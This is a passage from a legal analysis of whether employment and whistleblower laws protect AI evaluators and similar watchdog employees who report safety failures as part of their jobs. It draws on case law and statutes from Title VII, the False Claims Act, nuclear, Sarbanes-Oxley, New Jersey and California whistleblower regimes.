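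In *Patterson v. Georgia Pacific* (Carnes, 2022), the court held that Title VII protects "any" employee who has opposed an unlawful practice, and that the ordinary meaning of "opposed" includes opposition by people whose job is to object. Judge Carnes wrote, "Opposition is opposition, whether the opposer is drawing a manager's salary or not." Both sides had argued about whether the manager rule was good policy, but he left that to Congress. The court also held that it made no difference that Patterson had opposed a former employer's conduct. An evaluator could use that holding if she found that software her company sells would lead its customers to discriminate.

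Neither court decided whether the rule belongs in wage law. Myles (2023) concludes in *Managers Are People, Too!* that a human resources manager's chances depend on which court hears the case. An AI evaluator's chances would depend as much on the wording of the statute. A court would be more likely to follow *Patterson* if the law protects people who "oppose" dangerous conduct, but could still follow *McKenzie* if it protects people who "file a complaint".

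The difference in wording does not fully explain the results. The wage law says "any complaint" and has no exception for managers either. If a sales clerk had told Renberg that the company was underpaying her for overtime, the Tenth Circuit would have treated that as a complaint. The judges excluded McKenzie because of their view of the law's purpose, and other judges could do the same with a broadly worded AI statute unless it expressly covered reports made as part of the job.

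### Notice under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act penalises companies that defraud the federal government and lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. It could cover an AI developer that lied about its safety tests to get paid by a federal agency. The Act also prohibits retaliation, but the employee must show that her employer knew about her protected activity, which compliance staff have found especially hard to prove.

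Until 2009 the Act protected only steps taken "in furtherance of" a fraud lawsuit. Several appeals courts therefore refused to protect employees who reported fraud to a supervisor but took no steps towards suing. In *Ramseyer v. Century Healthcare* (1996), an opinion by Judge Ebel, who also wrote *McKenzie*, the Tenth Circuit applied a stricter test to employees whose job includes investigating fraud. Their employer may presume they are just doing their job when they report it, so to win they must "make clear" that they are doing something more.

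This made some sense under the Act's old wording, which protected only steps towards a lawsuit. An employer that receives a routine compliance report has little reason to expect one. In 2009 Congress extended protection to "other efforts to stop" violations. A compliance officer who reports fraud to her manager is usually trying to stop it, so an employer that knows about the report would seem to know about the protected activity too.

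The Tenth Circuit rejected that conclusion in the case of Julie Reed, a senior quality control analyst at KeyPoint Government Solutions. KeyPoint ran background checks on people who needed security clearances. Reed alleged that investigators were submitting incomplete or false work and that managers had falsified reports about how they had handled violations. She reported problems to her supervisor, some of them in a monthly spreadsheet, and raised concerns with regional and field managers and the director responsible for the government contract. KeyPoint later dismissed her.

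The Tenth Circuit (2019) held that the trial judge had wrongly applied the pre-2009 law, but it upheld the dismissal of Reed's retaliation claim. It said that nothing in the amendment undercut the reasoning in *Ramseyer*, and did not consider whether the new wording had weakened the link between a job-duty report and lack of notice. Reed argued that she had gone outside her chain of command. The court did not decide whether that could have been enough to give notice, because she had not described her normal chain of command in her complaint. The judges could not rule out that talking to regional managers was part of her job. Her references to "her staff" and to regular monthly reports also counted against her, because they made the work look routine.

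The same decision revived Reed's separate claim that KeyPoint had defrauded the government. The company later settled, according to Law Week Colorado's *Longtime Whistleblower Suit Against Colorado Company Settles*. Reed had no remedy for losing her job, but the government rewarded her for her part in exposing the fraud, according to her lawyers' account, The Employment Law Group's *U.S. Government Rewards Whistleblower for Role in Security Clearance Fraud Case*.

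Other courts have interpreted notice more broadly. The Tenth Circuit contrasted Reed's case with *Schweizer v. Oce* (2012), a DC Circuit case. Schweizer, who checked compliance with government contracts, kept investigating after her supervisor told her to stop. She went to his boss twice, described specific violations of the Act and pleaded with him to save the company from legal trouble. The company fired her for disobeying orders and ignoring the chain of command, and the DC Circuit allowed her claim to proceed.

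In *Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted the *Ramseyer* presumption even after the 2009 amendment. But it let a senior quality assurance director proceed with his claim, partly because Gilead knew he had raised concerns outside his chain of command. This matters for AI testers because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where several leading developers are based. PubKGroup's *False Claims Act Retaliation Decision Calls into Question Heightened Notice Standard* reports that at least one court has gone further and questioned the stricter standard.

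### Recent appeals: danger is not fraud

Employees have also lost appeals because they reported regulatory problems without connecting them to fraud on the government. In September 2025 the Seventh Circuit ruled against Jeffrey Lewis, who had warned the drug company AbbVie about possible regulatory violations. The court held that these warnings did not put the company on notice that he was alleging fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *AbbVie Beats Employee's Would-Be Whistleblower Suit on Appeal* (2025).

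A 2026 decision involved facts closer to AI testing. Over two weeks, Lisenby, an employee of the medical device company Olympus, told the company that it had broken federal rules on design quality and product testing. The Third Circuit recounts that Olympus, which sold devices to the government, eliminated his job soon afterwards. The court upheld the dismissal of his False Claims Act retaliation claim, as Mealey's *3rd Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of FCA Retaliation Claim Against Device Maker* (2026) reported in August. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that his complaint did not show a reasonable belief that Olympus had submitted, or would submit, false claims for payment. His claim failed because of what he reported, so he would have lost even if product testing had nothing to do with his job.

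However, an employee does not have to prove the fraud. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit revived the retaliation claim of a man whose employer dismissed him after he accused it of obtaining visas by fraud. His fraud claim failed, but the law firm NT Lakis notes that the Act protects employees who investigate matters that could reasonably lead to a viable case. The court listed only two elements of a retaliation claim, protected activity and retaliation because of it, with no separate notice requirement. The employer's knowledge still matters, since a company can hardly retaliate against someone for something it doesn't know about.

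### Should job-duty reports be excluded?

Employers' most practical argument is that they must be able to judge their employees' work, and the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Garcetti*. Judging an evaluator's work is harder if every criticism of a report could become evidence of retaliation.

Causation rules already deal with much of this problem. In *McKenzie*, the judge told the jurors to find for the company if it would have dismissed McKenzie anyway, but they did not believe its reasons. In Title VII cases, an employee must show that each reason her employer gives is false and that retaliation was the real reason. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (2021), which enforces Title VII, argued in Patterson's case that protections like these were enough to stop weak claims. The Fourth Circuit also lets employers discipline employees whose opposition is too disruptive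 or insubordinate.

These protections help employers less under contributing-factor statutes, where a reprimand for a careless error in a report can look like retaliation for the report. That is a reason to require stronger proof of retaliation, as Congress did for federal auditors and investigators, but it does not justify rejecting a claim like McKenzie's after a jury has found retaliation.

The Fifth Circuit's version of the argument, in the wage case *Hagan v. Echostar* (2008), was about the number of lawsuits. The court warned that employment could become a "litigation minefield" if a manager's ordinary work counted as protected activity. This worry is more serious with evaluators than with most managers, because evaluators report so often that any dismissal will closely follow a report. In *Patterson*, the dismissal came one week after the company learned of the testimony, and that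 timing helped establish a possible causal link. An evaluator's employer might still win, but only after paying for evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial, whereas a job-duty exclusion can end the case at the start.

Judge Krause answered that excluding these employees would do more harm. The people best placed to help victims of discrimination, such as human resources staff and lawyers, would lack protection and learn to keep quiet. The same is true of AI evaluators, who may be the only people in a company to have seen a dangerous result. Extra lawsuits are a real burden, but the courts that worry about them have not shown that this burden outweighs the harm of silence. The manager rule also does not prevent all lawsuits, because employees and companies can still argue about which actions are part of the job.

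The need for notice is a better argument for the manager rule. Alarming test results look much alike, so it is reasonable to ask an employee to say when she thinks she has found wrongdoing. But she can do that without leaving her role. DeMasters's managers knew what he thought, since they rebuked him for it before dismissing him.

If courts demand more than a clear statement, they give employees a reason to bypass internal channels. Schweizer's disobedience helped prove that the company had notice, but it was also the company's stated reason for dismissing her. Judge Krause described a similar "tightrope" under the manager rule, where an employee has to step outside her role to gain protection but may lose that protection if she seems insubordinate. A safety-conscious developer should not want the law to protect its evaluators only after they break its procedures.

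Another argument for the manager rule is implicit in *McKenzie*. A personnel director represents the company in its dealings with employees, so her advice about their legal claims is in a sense the company's own. Few AI evaluators have that role. Most test products, and many have no managerial authority, so a court could decline to extend the rule to them. But Judge Ebel also described McKenzie simply as an employee doing her job, and a court could apply that description to a junior tester just as easily.

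### Applying the rules to a failed safety test

The tester whose model failed its developer's safety threshold told her manager at step 1 and senior leadership at step 2. Neither the wage law nor Title VII covers her finding, so the example assumes that a new statute protects people who complain about dangerous AI systems and that a court applies the manager rule to it.

The tester would have no protection at step 1, because filing results is her job. She would probably have none at step 2 either. McKenzie took her concerns to the company's president and still lost, because she was advising the company rather than opposing it. The tester would be in much the same position if she told senior leadership that the release could expose the company to lawsuits. She would have a better case if she said she objected to the release and would report it to a regulator unless the company delayed it.

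A court that followed *Patterson* would disregard whether the report was part of her job, but would still require her to have opposed something. A score in a spreadsheet might not count as opposition. If she wrote at step 1 that releasing the model would be dangerous and unlawful, she would have a good claim to protection even though she had told only her manager.

The False Claims Act could apply only if government money was involved. Suppose the developer is selling the model to a federal agency under a contract that requires the model to meet the threshold, and is about to certify falsely that it does. If she had only filed the result, the presumption would probably defeat her claim at step 1 in the Tenth Circuit, because the company hired her to test against the threshold and report failures.

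At step 2 the outcome would depend on the court and the company's procedures. In the Ninth Circuit, taking the finding outside her chain of command would help show notice. In the Tenth Circuit that question is still open, and she would at least have to describe her duties and normal reporting line in her complaint, which Reed failed to do. If the developer's safety policy tells evaluators to take unresolved disagreements to senior leadership, a court may treat step 2 as part of her job too, which could make her warning harder to protect.

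She can reduce this risk by describing the fraud specifically. "The model failed the threshold" is only a test result, and even "the model is dangerous" might fail for the same reason as Lisenby's warnings about product testing. She would be much safer writing that the company is about to tell the agency that the model passed, that this is false, that the agency will pay because of that claim, and that she is asking the company to stop.

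## Federal and state laws that protect inspectors, auditors and safety staff

Under the manager rule, an employee whose job is to report problems has less protection when she reports them. Other courts and legislatures have decided that inspectors, auditors and medical officers need protection because finding problems is their job. But most of the laws that protect them cover only one industry or one kind of wrongdoing, so few would help an AI evaluator directly.

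### Nuclear inspectors

Quality-control inspectors at nuclear plants are a close precedent for AI evaluators. Their employers pay them to find faults in the company's own work, and each fault they find can cause delay and expense.

Robert Mackowiak inspected welding for University Nuclear Systems, a subcontractor at a nuclear plant under construction in Richland, Washington. He had to red-tag any faulty item and file a report, and work could not resume until the company's engineers resolved the problem. In September 1981 he and his wife, also an inspector there, met investigators from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at their home and told them about quality problems. On 22 October the investigators discussed the allegations with the company, which gave Mackowiak a written warning about his attitude the same day. In December he reported that staff might be falsifying records. The company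 laid him off in January 1982 but kept some inspectors with less seniority. It admitted that he was technically competent and cited only his attitude to justify the layoff.

The Energy Reorganization Act protected workers who took part in a nuclear safety proceeding or "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear laws. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.* (1984), the Ninth Circuit held that this covered inspectors' internal complaints. Federal rules required the company to give its inspectors enough authority and freedom to identify problems, so the court saw their everyday work as part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enforcement. The company objected that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors, but the court answered that companies may not dismiss inspectors "because they do their jobs too well".

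The court sent Mackowiak's case back because the Secretary of Labor had not separated the protected parts of his "bad attitude" from the rest. His report about falsified records was probably protected, but he had also red-tagged a tool store, without authority, while its attendant was away for half an hour. An evaluator with a reputation for being difficult would have her conduct examined in the same way. If the protected and unprotected parts could not be separated, the employer would bear the risk, which helps her.

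James Wells inspected equipment at the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. In June 1983 he reported safety problems, and Kansas Gas & Electric told him that day that he was dismissed for not getting along with colleagues. He protested, and his superiors gave him a second chance. In August he filed another safety report, and his supervisor gave him 48 hours to document several of his qualifications. He produced the papers within two weeks, but the company refused to rehire him, although it had kept other employees whose backgrounds it had trouble verifying. In *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985), the Tenth Circuit followed *Mackowiak* and enforced an order to reinstate him with back pay. It called inspection programmes like Wolf Creek's the "eyes and ears" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The same court later ruled against McKenzie, the personnel director, and Reed, the background-check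 analyst, whose jobs were not backed by a regulator's rules.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, disagreed. Charles Atchison inspected welds for Brown & Root at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. In March 1982 he reported defects in welds near the ones he was responsible for, and a later inspection confirmed some of them. The company dismissed him in April, after a senior manager wrote that "he refuses to limit his scope of responsibility". In *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984), the court held that the Act protected only employees who had contact with a government body. Atchison lost because he had reported the defects only inside the company, even though he had gone beyond his job, as the manager rule would have required.

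In 1977, Congress amended the mine safety law to expressly protect complaints to the mine's operator. It wrote the nuclear provision a year later without those words, which suggested to the Fifth Circuit that Congress had left internal complaints out. The Tenth Circuit disagreed, noting that Congress had copied the nuclear provision from the older mining law, which courts had already read to cover internal complaints. The court also relied on the Commission's regulations, which did not require a formal proceeding.

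The Fifth Circuit's more practical worry was that protecting an inspector's reports might mean protecting any disagreement about safety between a plant and its engineers or architects. This is a fair concern about AI companies too, where many employees have opinions about safety. But the Act only barred a company from punishing an engineer for her report, and the company could still overrule her or discipline her for other reasons. The Secretary of Labor also answered the Fifth Circuit's approach in a 1987 decision under the Clean Air Act, reasoning that protecting internal complaints gives companies a chance to fix problems before the government has to step in.

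Congress settled the dispute in 1992 by amending the law to protect nuclear workers who notify their employer of an alleged violation. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the Fifth Circuit conceded in a 2005 footnote that *Brown & Root* had been wrong. The amendment does not mention job duties, but all three court cases were about inspectors' reports, so it would make little sense to read it as excluding those reports.

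An inspector must still show that her report concerned nuclear safety "definitively and specifically". In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014), a federal trial court refused to protect an employee who had argued with a supervisor about the severity rating of a violation. Both agreed that the plant should deal with the violation, so the court saw only a dispute about priority. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2016. Evaluators often have this kind of argument. An evaluator who wants a finding rated "critical" when her manager wants "moderate" should explain what depends on the rating, for example that a "moderate" rating will let the company release a model that helps people make weapons.

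*Mackowiak* is also hard to apply to AI because the decision rests on federal rules that made inspectors part of a licensing system. AI evaluators may do equally important work, but they have no comparable role in federal regulation.

### Auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a supervisor but does not mention job duties. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, had to decide whether the law protected reports that an auditor named Robinson made as part of her job. She worked for Morgan Stanley's Discover card business and complained about issues including computer security, technology spending, and when the company recorded losses from customers' bankruptcies. An administrative law judge had ruled that the bankruptcy complaint was unprotected to the extent that she made it as part of her duties.

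In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held that an auditor's reports can be protected even when reporting is part of her job, because nothing in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act says that a report "must involve actions outside the complainant's assigned duties". But the board protected only Robinson's complaint about bankruptcies, an issue that could have caused the company to misstate its finances by $8 million, and she lost on causation. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2010), she had missed deadlines and rejected feedback, and she had first raised the bankruptcy issue in 2001 without suffering for it. Her critics included people she had audited. Such evidence deserves some caution, since an AI evaluator's reviews may also come from the team whose release she delayed.

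Mary Barker's case was less clearly about routine work. As an associate director at the bank UBS, she compared its records with its actual holdings of seats and shares in stock exchanges. Her team found holdings missing from the balance sheet. UBS sold some of them for more than $50 million and gave her a "Thank You Award", then dismissed her in a round of job cuts in May 2008.

In *Barker v. UBS AG* (2012), UBS argued that the plaintiff had only been doing her job. A 2011 ruling from Tennessee supported that argument because it required an employee to "step outside" her role. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut instead cited *Robinson* and held that a jury could find the plaintiff's reports protected. But it also relied on her evidence that she had gone beyond her assignment by contacting the exchanges, and that her supervisor had told her not to discuss the findings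 with senior management. *Barker* is therefore weaker support than *Robinson* for an evaluator who only files her results. In *Yang v. Navigators Group*, a federal court in New York held more directly that an insurer's chief risk officer did not lose protection by performing the duties of her position, according to the summary in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*.

Barker did not have to use the word "fraud", and the court used her own training and experience to judge whether her belief was reasonable. A mistake about securities law that would defeat a lawyer's claim would therefore probably not defeat a claim by an evaluator with a computer science degree.

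The *Barker* court said it owed deference to the board's decisions, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves whether Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports that employees make as part of their jobs. The board's reading should survive because it follows the words of the statute, but employers can challenge it more easily than they could in 2012.

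### New Jersey's "watchdog" employees

Joel Lippman's job was probably more like an AI evaluator's than any auditor's job is. He was chief medical officer of Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that makes surgical devices, and he sat on a board that assessed the products' risks to patients. He repeatedly argued that the company should withdraw products, keep them off the market or study them further. Other executives often resisted, though Ethicon followed many of his recommendations. In April 2006 he pressed for the recall of a product he thought dangerous. Ethicon recalled it within weeks and dismissed him on 15 May.

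The company said it fired Lippman for an inappropriate relationship with a subordinate. The executive who gave that reason knew of no written policy against such relationships and of no one else the company had even disciplined for one. A trial judge dismissed the claim without deciding whether that was the real reason, because raising safety issues was Lippman's job.

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" certain practices. In *Lippman v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2015), Ethicon argued that an executive cannot object to a policy he is helping to make. Justice LaVecchia, writing for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court, rejected that argument. Objecting means expressing disapproval, which people can do at work. The phrase "refuses to participate in" supports the same reading, because employers mostly ask people to take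 part in things that fall within their jobs.

An intermediate court had also sided with Lippman, but it required "watchdog" employees to exhaust every internal channel first unless they had refused to take part in the conduct they objected to. The Supreme Court removed that condition because the Act does not contain it. Ethicon had warned that protecting these employees would make it risky to discipline them for poor judgement, and that companies would stop trusting them with important decisions. The Supreme Court left it to the legislature to decide whether to place any special burden on them.

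The Act also covers an unusually broad range of conduct, including practices that an employee reasonably believes are "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety or the environment. In 1998 the same court applied this provision to Myron Mehlman, a Mobil toxicologist who had told managers in Japan that their petrol contained too much benzene. The provision applied even though the people at risk lived in another country.

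An evaluator in New Jersey could use this ground to report a dangerous model, but she would have to identify the public policy. The developer's own safety threshold probably would not be enough, because in *Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014) the New Jersey court rejected the claim of a nurse who relied on a professional code of ethics and the employer's policies. The evaluator would do better to cite a law against the harm itself, such as one on chemical weapons, although a court might still question whether that law applies to releasing software. Before she goes to a public body, the Act generally requires her to notify her employer and give it a chance to correct the problem.

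### Ordinary-course clauses

Several federal laws expressly protect reports that employees make as part of their jobs. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 protects employees who provide information about violations "whether at the employee's initiative or in the ordinary course of the employee's duties" (OSHA, *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*). The food-safety law of January 2011 uses identical words (U.S. Code, *Employee protections*, 2011). The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 similarly protects reports made "in the ordinary course of the duties of the employee".

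With this wording, an employer can no longer argue that a report was unprotected because the employee was paid to make it. The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers, says the clause prevents the duty-speech doctrine from applying to food-safety claims. The clause also treats reports made as part of the job like any others, so a court has no basis for demanding more from an inspector than from a colleague who found the same problem by chance. The Whistleblower Protection Act gives federal auditors and investigators no such assurance.

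The employee must still prove the other elements of her claim, and the clause does not expand the subjects a law covers. An evaluator who tests a bank's chatbot and finds that it misstates loan fees could use the consumer-finance law. One who tests a talking toy could use the consumer-product law, even if no safety standard covers what she found. That law requires a manufacturer to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, so a company that hides such a risk is breaking the law. A general chatbot with no physical product attached is much less certain to count as a "consumer product".

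The clauses could even hurt employees under older laws. An employer could argue that Congress knew how to protect job-duty reports in 2008 and so must have meant to leave them out of Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly about the mining law in *Brown & Root*, and Congress later showed that the court had guessed wrong. The argument is even weaker when the clearer law came later, since Congress may have added the words to correct courts that were misreading the older laws.

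### Aircraft certifiers and company auditors

Retaliation claims usually begin after someone has lost a job, but Congress has tried to protect aircraft certifiers while they are still doing the work.

The FAA allows some manufacturers' employees to certify aircraft on its behalf, so Boeing pays engineers who approve its designs for the government. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the certifiers who replied perceived potential "undue pressure".

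Congress responded in December 2020 with section 44742 of Title 49 of the US Code. It prohibits supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft from interfering with these employees' certification work. Interference includes harassing, berating or threatening a certifier to influence her decisions, and giving her other duties that conflict with her certification duties. She must report interference to a designated office in the company, and the office investigates and passes credible reports to the FAA. The supervisor can personally face a civil penalty.

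The law protects the work the certifier was assigned, so nobody has to decide whether she was a whistleblower. A similar rule would help an evaluator whose manager threatens her until she lowers a severity rating, or makes her responsible for the launch date of the model she is testing. Either action might be too minor to support a retaliation claim. But the penalty does not compensate the certifier, who needs a separate aviation whistleblower law if the company dismisses her. The rule also depends on a regulator having delegated some of its own work, and evaluators at AI companies do not certify models for any regulator.

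Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, added in 1995, takes another approach by requiring accounting firms to escalate what they find when they audit public companies:

1. If the firm learns of a likely illegal act, it must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts, the company fails to take proper action, and that failure would justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation, the firm must report to the full board.
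3. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day. An auditor that resigns must still send the report.

Private parties cannot sue the firm over what it says in those final reports. If a client accuses the auditor of disloyalty, the auditor can also answer that its duty left it no choice. An AI evaluator with a similar duty would know that going to senior leadership was part of her job, and her employer could hardly call it insubordination.

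Section 10A gives limited protection. The immunity belongs to the accounting firm and covers private lawsuits, so it does not stop a client from hiring a different auditor the next year. It also does not directly protect a junior accountant whose own firm wants her to keep quiet. The duty begins with an illegal act, so a danger that breaks no law would not trigger it.

### Dangers that break no law

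Most of these statutes protect only reports about particular subjects. The nuclear law covers nuclear safety, and the food law covers food. Sarbanes-Oxley covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and breaches of federal law on shareholder fraud. State law is often limited in a similar way.

Robinson's unsuccessful complaints show how this could leave an evaluator unprotected. They were about computer security, which had no direct connection to the listed frauds. An evaluator who warns that a model is easy to steal would have the same difficulty, even if the theft would endanger far more people than a misdated credit card loss.

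One important exception is Section 4712 of Title 41, which protects employees of most civilian federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if it involves no fraud or broken rule. They can report it to a manager or colleague whose job includes investigating or addressing misconduct. An evaluator at a developer with such a contract should look at this law first. But it has no ordinary-course clause, so the developer could still argue that her report was just part of her job.

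### When a safety finding becomes fraud

A safety finding can fall under the fraud laws when it contradicts something the developer has told someone. If a tester finds that a model fails its developer's published threshold, and the developer releases it without comment, she has evidence of a danger and perhaps of a broken promise. If the developer announces that the model passed, she also has evidence of a lie, and her protection depends largely on who was meant to rely on that announcement.

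Sarbanes-Oxley can protect an evaluator who reports investor fraud, but the developer must normally be a public company or a contractor to one. The evaluator must reasonably believe that the developer is misleading investors about the test, or is likely to. It isn't enough that bad news about safety could lower the share price. Gibson Dunn (2009), a law firm, describes a decision in which the review board called that connection "too attenuated". Vague complaints also fail. In 2020 the board rejected the claim of a Wal-Mart employee who had complained about a lack of "internal controls", according to Proskauer's *ARB Affirms Dismissal of SOX Whistleblower Claim for Lack of Protected Activity* (2021).

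Whether a developer's statement about safety could be fraud depends on its exact words. "We take safety seriously" is usually too vague. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a shareholder suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics because such codes express aspirations. A statement in an annual report that every released model scored below a particular limit is a factual claim that an evaluator's test result could show to be false. A published promise to test future models is harder to classify. It could be fraudulent if the company never intended to keep it, but not necessarily if the company made it sincerely and later changed its mind.

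Lies to customers may count as well. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications. Roberts, Gerson and Schuch, lawyers at a firm that represents employers, explain that in *Brown v. Lockheed Martin* the review board protected an employee who reasonably believed she was reporting mail or wire fraud, whether or not it harmed shareholders. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2013. So if a publicly traded developer sells access to the model by falsely telling hospitals that it passed, the tester may have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley even if investors never hear about it.

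The False Claims Act covers fraud on a government customer. The developer must knowingly make a false claim for payment, or a false statement that matters to one. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company can defraud the government by describing what it supplied while hiding that it broke an important requirement. The requirement must matter to the decision to pay. If the agency sees the failed result and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. The tester therefore needs to know what the contract requires and what the developer told the agency, and an evaluator in a technical team may never have seen either.

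The table shows how one extra fact can change the law that might protect her report.

| What she reports besides the failed test | Federal law that might apply |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | Usually none |
| The model is a substantial and specific danger to the public, and the developer is a civilian federal contractor | Section 4712 of Title 41 |
| The developer is telling investors that the model passed | Sarbanes-Oxley, if the developer is a covered company |
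| The developer is telling paying customers that it passed | Sarbanes-Oxley, as wire fraud, if the developer is a covered company |
| The developer is hiding the failure from an agency whose contract requires a pass | False Claims Act |

Somewhat perversely, a tester has better protection if she reports that her employer lied about a moderately risky model than if she reports a catastrophic risk that her employer was honest about.

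### Whistleblower awards for compliance and audit staff

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower whose original information about securities violations leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. The SEC's rules generally exclude from these awards people whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, and employees of outside firms hired to do that work.

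The SEC excluded these employees because companies rely on them to find problems and fix them internally. If an auditor could earn a large award by taking each finding straight to the government, she might be tempted to let a small problem grow, and managers might stop showing her sensitive material. The exclusion does not apply if she reasonably believes that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors, if she reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since she reported the problem internally to a suitable person. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an audit and compliance employee who reported a problem to the agency after the company failed to act on it within 120 days.

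It is unclear whether the exclusion covers AI evaluators. An evaluator who measures what a model can do is closer to a research scientist than to a compliance officer, but one who checks whether the company has kept the safety commitments in its investor filings could well be doing compliance work, whatever her job title. The 120-day wait may be far too long for her, because a developer can release and replace a model in that time. The exception for urgent cases covers financial harm rather than harm to the public.

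Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation does not depend on eligibility for an award. It offers double back pay and a much longer filing deadline than the 180 days allowed by Sarbanes-Oxley. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An evaluator who tells only her manager and senior leadership must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. To have Dodd-Frank's protection as well, she has to report to the SEC before her employer dismisses her, even if waiting would be better for her financially under the 120-day rule.

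## California and New York: state laws that cover job-duty reports

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report a breach of the law. Since January 2014 it has explicitly covered reports that are part of the employee's job. New York's general whistleblower law has had a similar clause since 2022 and also covers reports of dangers that break no law. In 2025 California added SB 53, which gives some AI developers' staff extra protection because safety is their job.

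### How California came to protect job-duty reports

For almost 30 years after its enactment in 1984, section 1102.5 protected only reports to a government or law enforcement agency. Green, a quality control inspector at a company that made aircraft parts, complained internally that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. In 1998 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 did not protect him because he had told only his employer. But it let him sue on the ground that his dismissal violated the public policy behind federal aviation safety rules. An AI evaluator in his position would have struggled to find an equivalent rule.

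Public employees were better placed because their employer was itself a government agency. Some of these agencies argued that an employee who was only doing her job was not a whistleblower, but California's appeals courts were unsympathetic. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), the trial judge had told jurors that passing information to a supervisor in the normal course of duties was not a protected disclosure. That rule seems to have come from *Huffman*, the federal case that Congress overrode the same year. The appeals court held that the instruction misstated California law.

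However, the *Mize-Kurzman* court approved some narrower limits. An employee had no protection for reporting facts that were already known, for telling a supervisor about the supervisor's own wrongdoing, or for merely trying to find out whether a practice was legal. Any of these limits could leave an evaluator unprotected, since the manager has often seen the result before the evaluator complains about it.

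Lawyers disagreed about where this left compliance staff. Advocate Magazine's *This is not a race* says numerous California courts had already protected job-duty reports, but a summary in the National Law Review described the old law as making an exception for employees with compliance duties. The legislature settled the question in 2013 with SB 496. In June, the bill did not yet mention job duties, and its author described it as "closing some loopholes", according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Bill Analysis* (2013). By September, it protected reports "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Bill Analysis* (2013).

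Neither analysis gives a reason for the new words. They may have been added because the bill also extended section 1102.5 to reports that private employees make inside their companies. That extension raised the question of whether the law protected reports that compliance officers make as a routine part of their jobs. SHRM (2014), an association of human resources professionals, gave a compliance officer as its example of someone the clause protects.

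California's standard jury instructions now let a judge tell jurors that a disclosure can be protected even though making it is part of the plaintiff's job. Justia's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2012) also lets the judge tell them that protection depends on the content of the disclosure rather than the motive for making it. An evaluator who files a report only because it is due does not lose protection for that reason.

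### Killgore v. SpecPro: the clause in use

Aaron Killgore was a program manager at SpecPro, a firm that helps government agencies write environmental assessments. In 2017 the US Army Reserve wanted an assessment of helicopter landing sites near Conroe, Texas. Killgore's team learned that the Army Reserve had been flying attack training missions there for more than a decade. The Army Reserve's project leader, Laura Caballero, told them to leave this out and keep no written record of the issue.

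Killgore told Caballero that the omission would break federal environmental law. By his account, he also raised its legality with his supervisor, William Emerson. Emerson told him to "do what the client asked" and said the goal was to keep Caballero happy so that SpecPro's contract would be renewed. On 22 June Caballero complained about Killgore at a meeting that SpecPro's general manager called his worst ever with a client. Emerson fired Killgore that afternoon.

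In December 2019, almost six years after the job-duty clause took effect, a federal trial judge rejected Killgore's claim, partly because his normal duties included talking to Caballero about such problems. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (Sanchez, 2022), because the statute protects reports whether or not making them is part of the employee's job. The court held that his reports to Emerson and to Caballero could each support a claim. Caballero worked for the government and, as Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Takes Broad View of Protected Activity* notes, had said she had no authority over Killgore, so his report to her counted as a report to a government agency.

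SpecPro also argued that no one could break the law until the assessment was signed, which happened after Killgore had left, but the court rejected this too. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to wait for a release to happen before objecting that it will be unlawful.

Killgore lost his claim under the part of section 1102.5 that protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity, because he had only objected. An evaluator whose manager tells her to delete a failed test can object, carry on working and keep her protection for the objection, but the protection for refusing applies only if she also refuses to delete the test.

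### Telling an employer what it already knows

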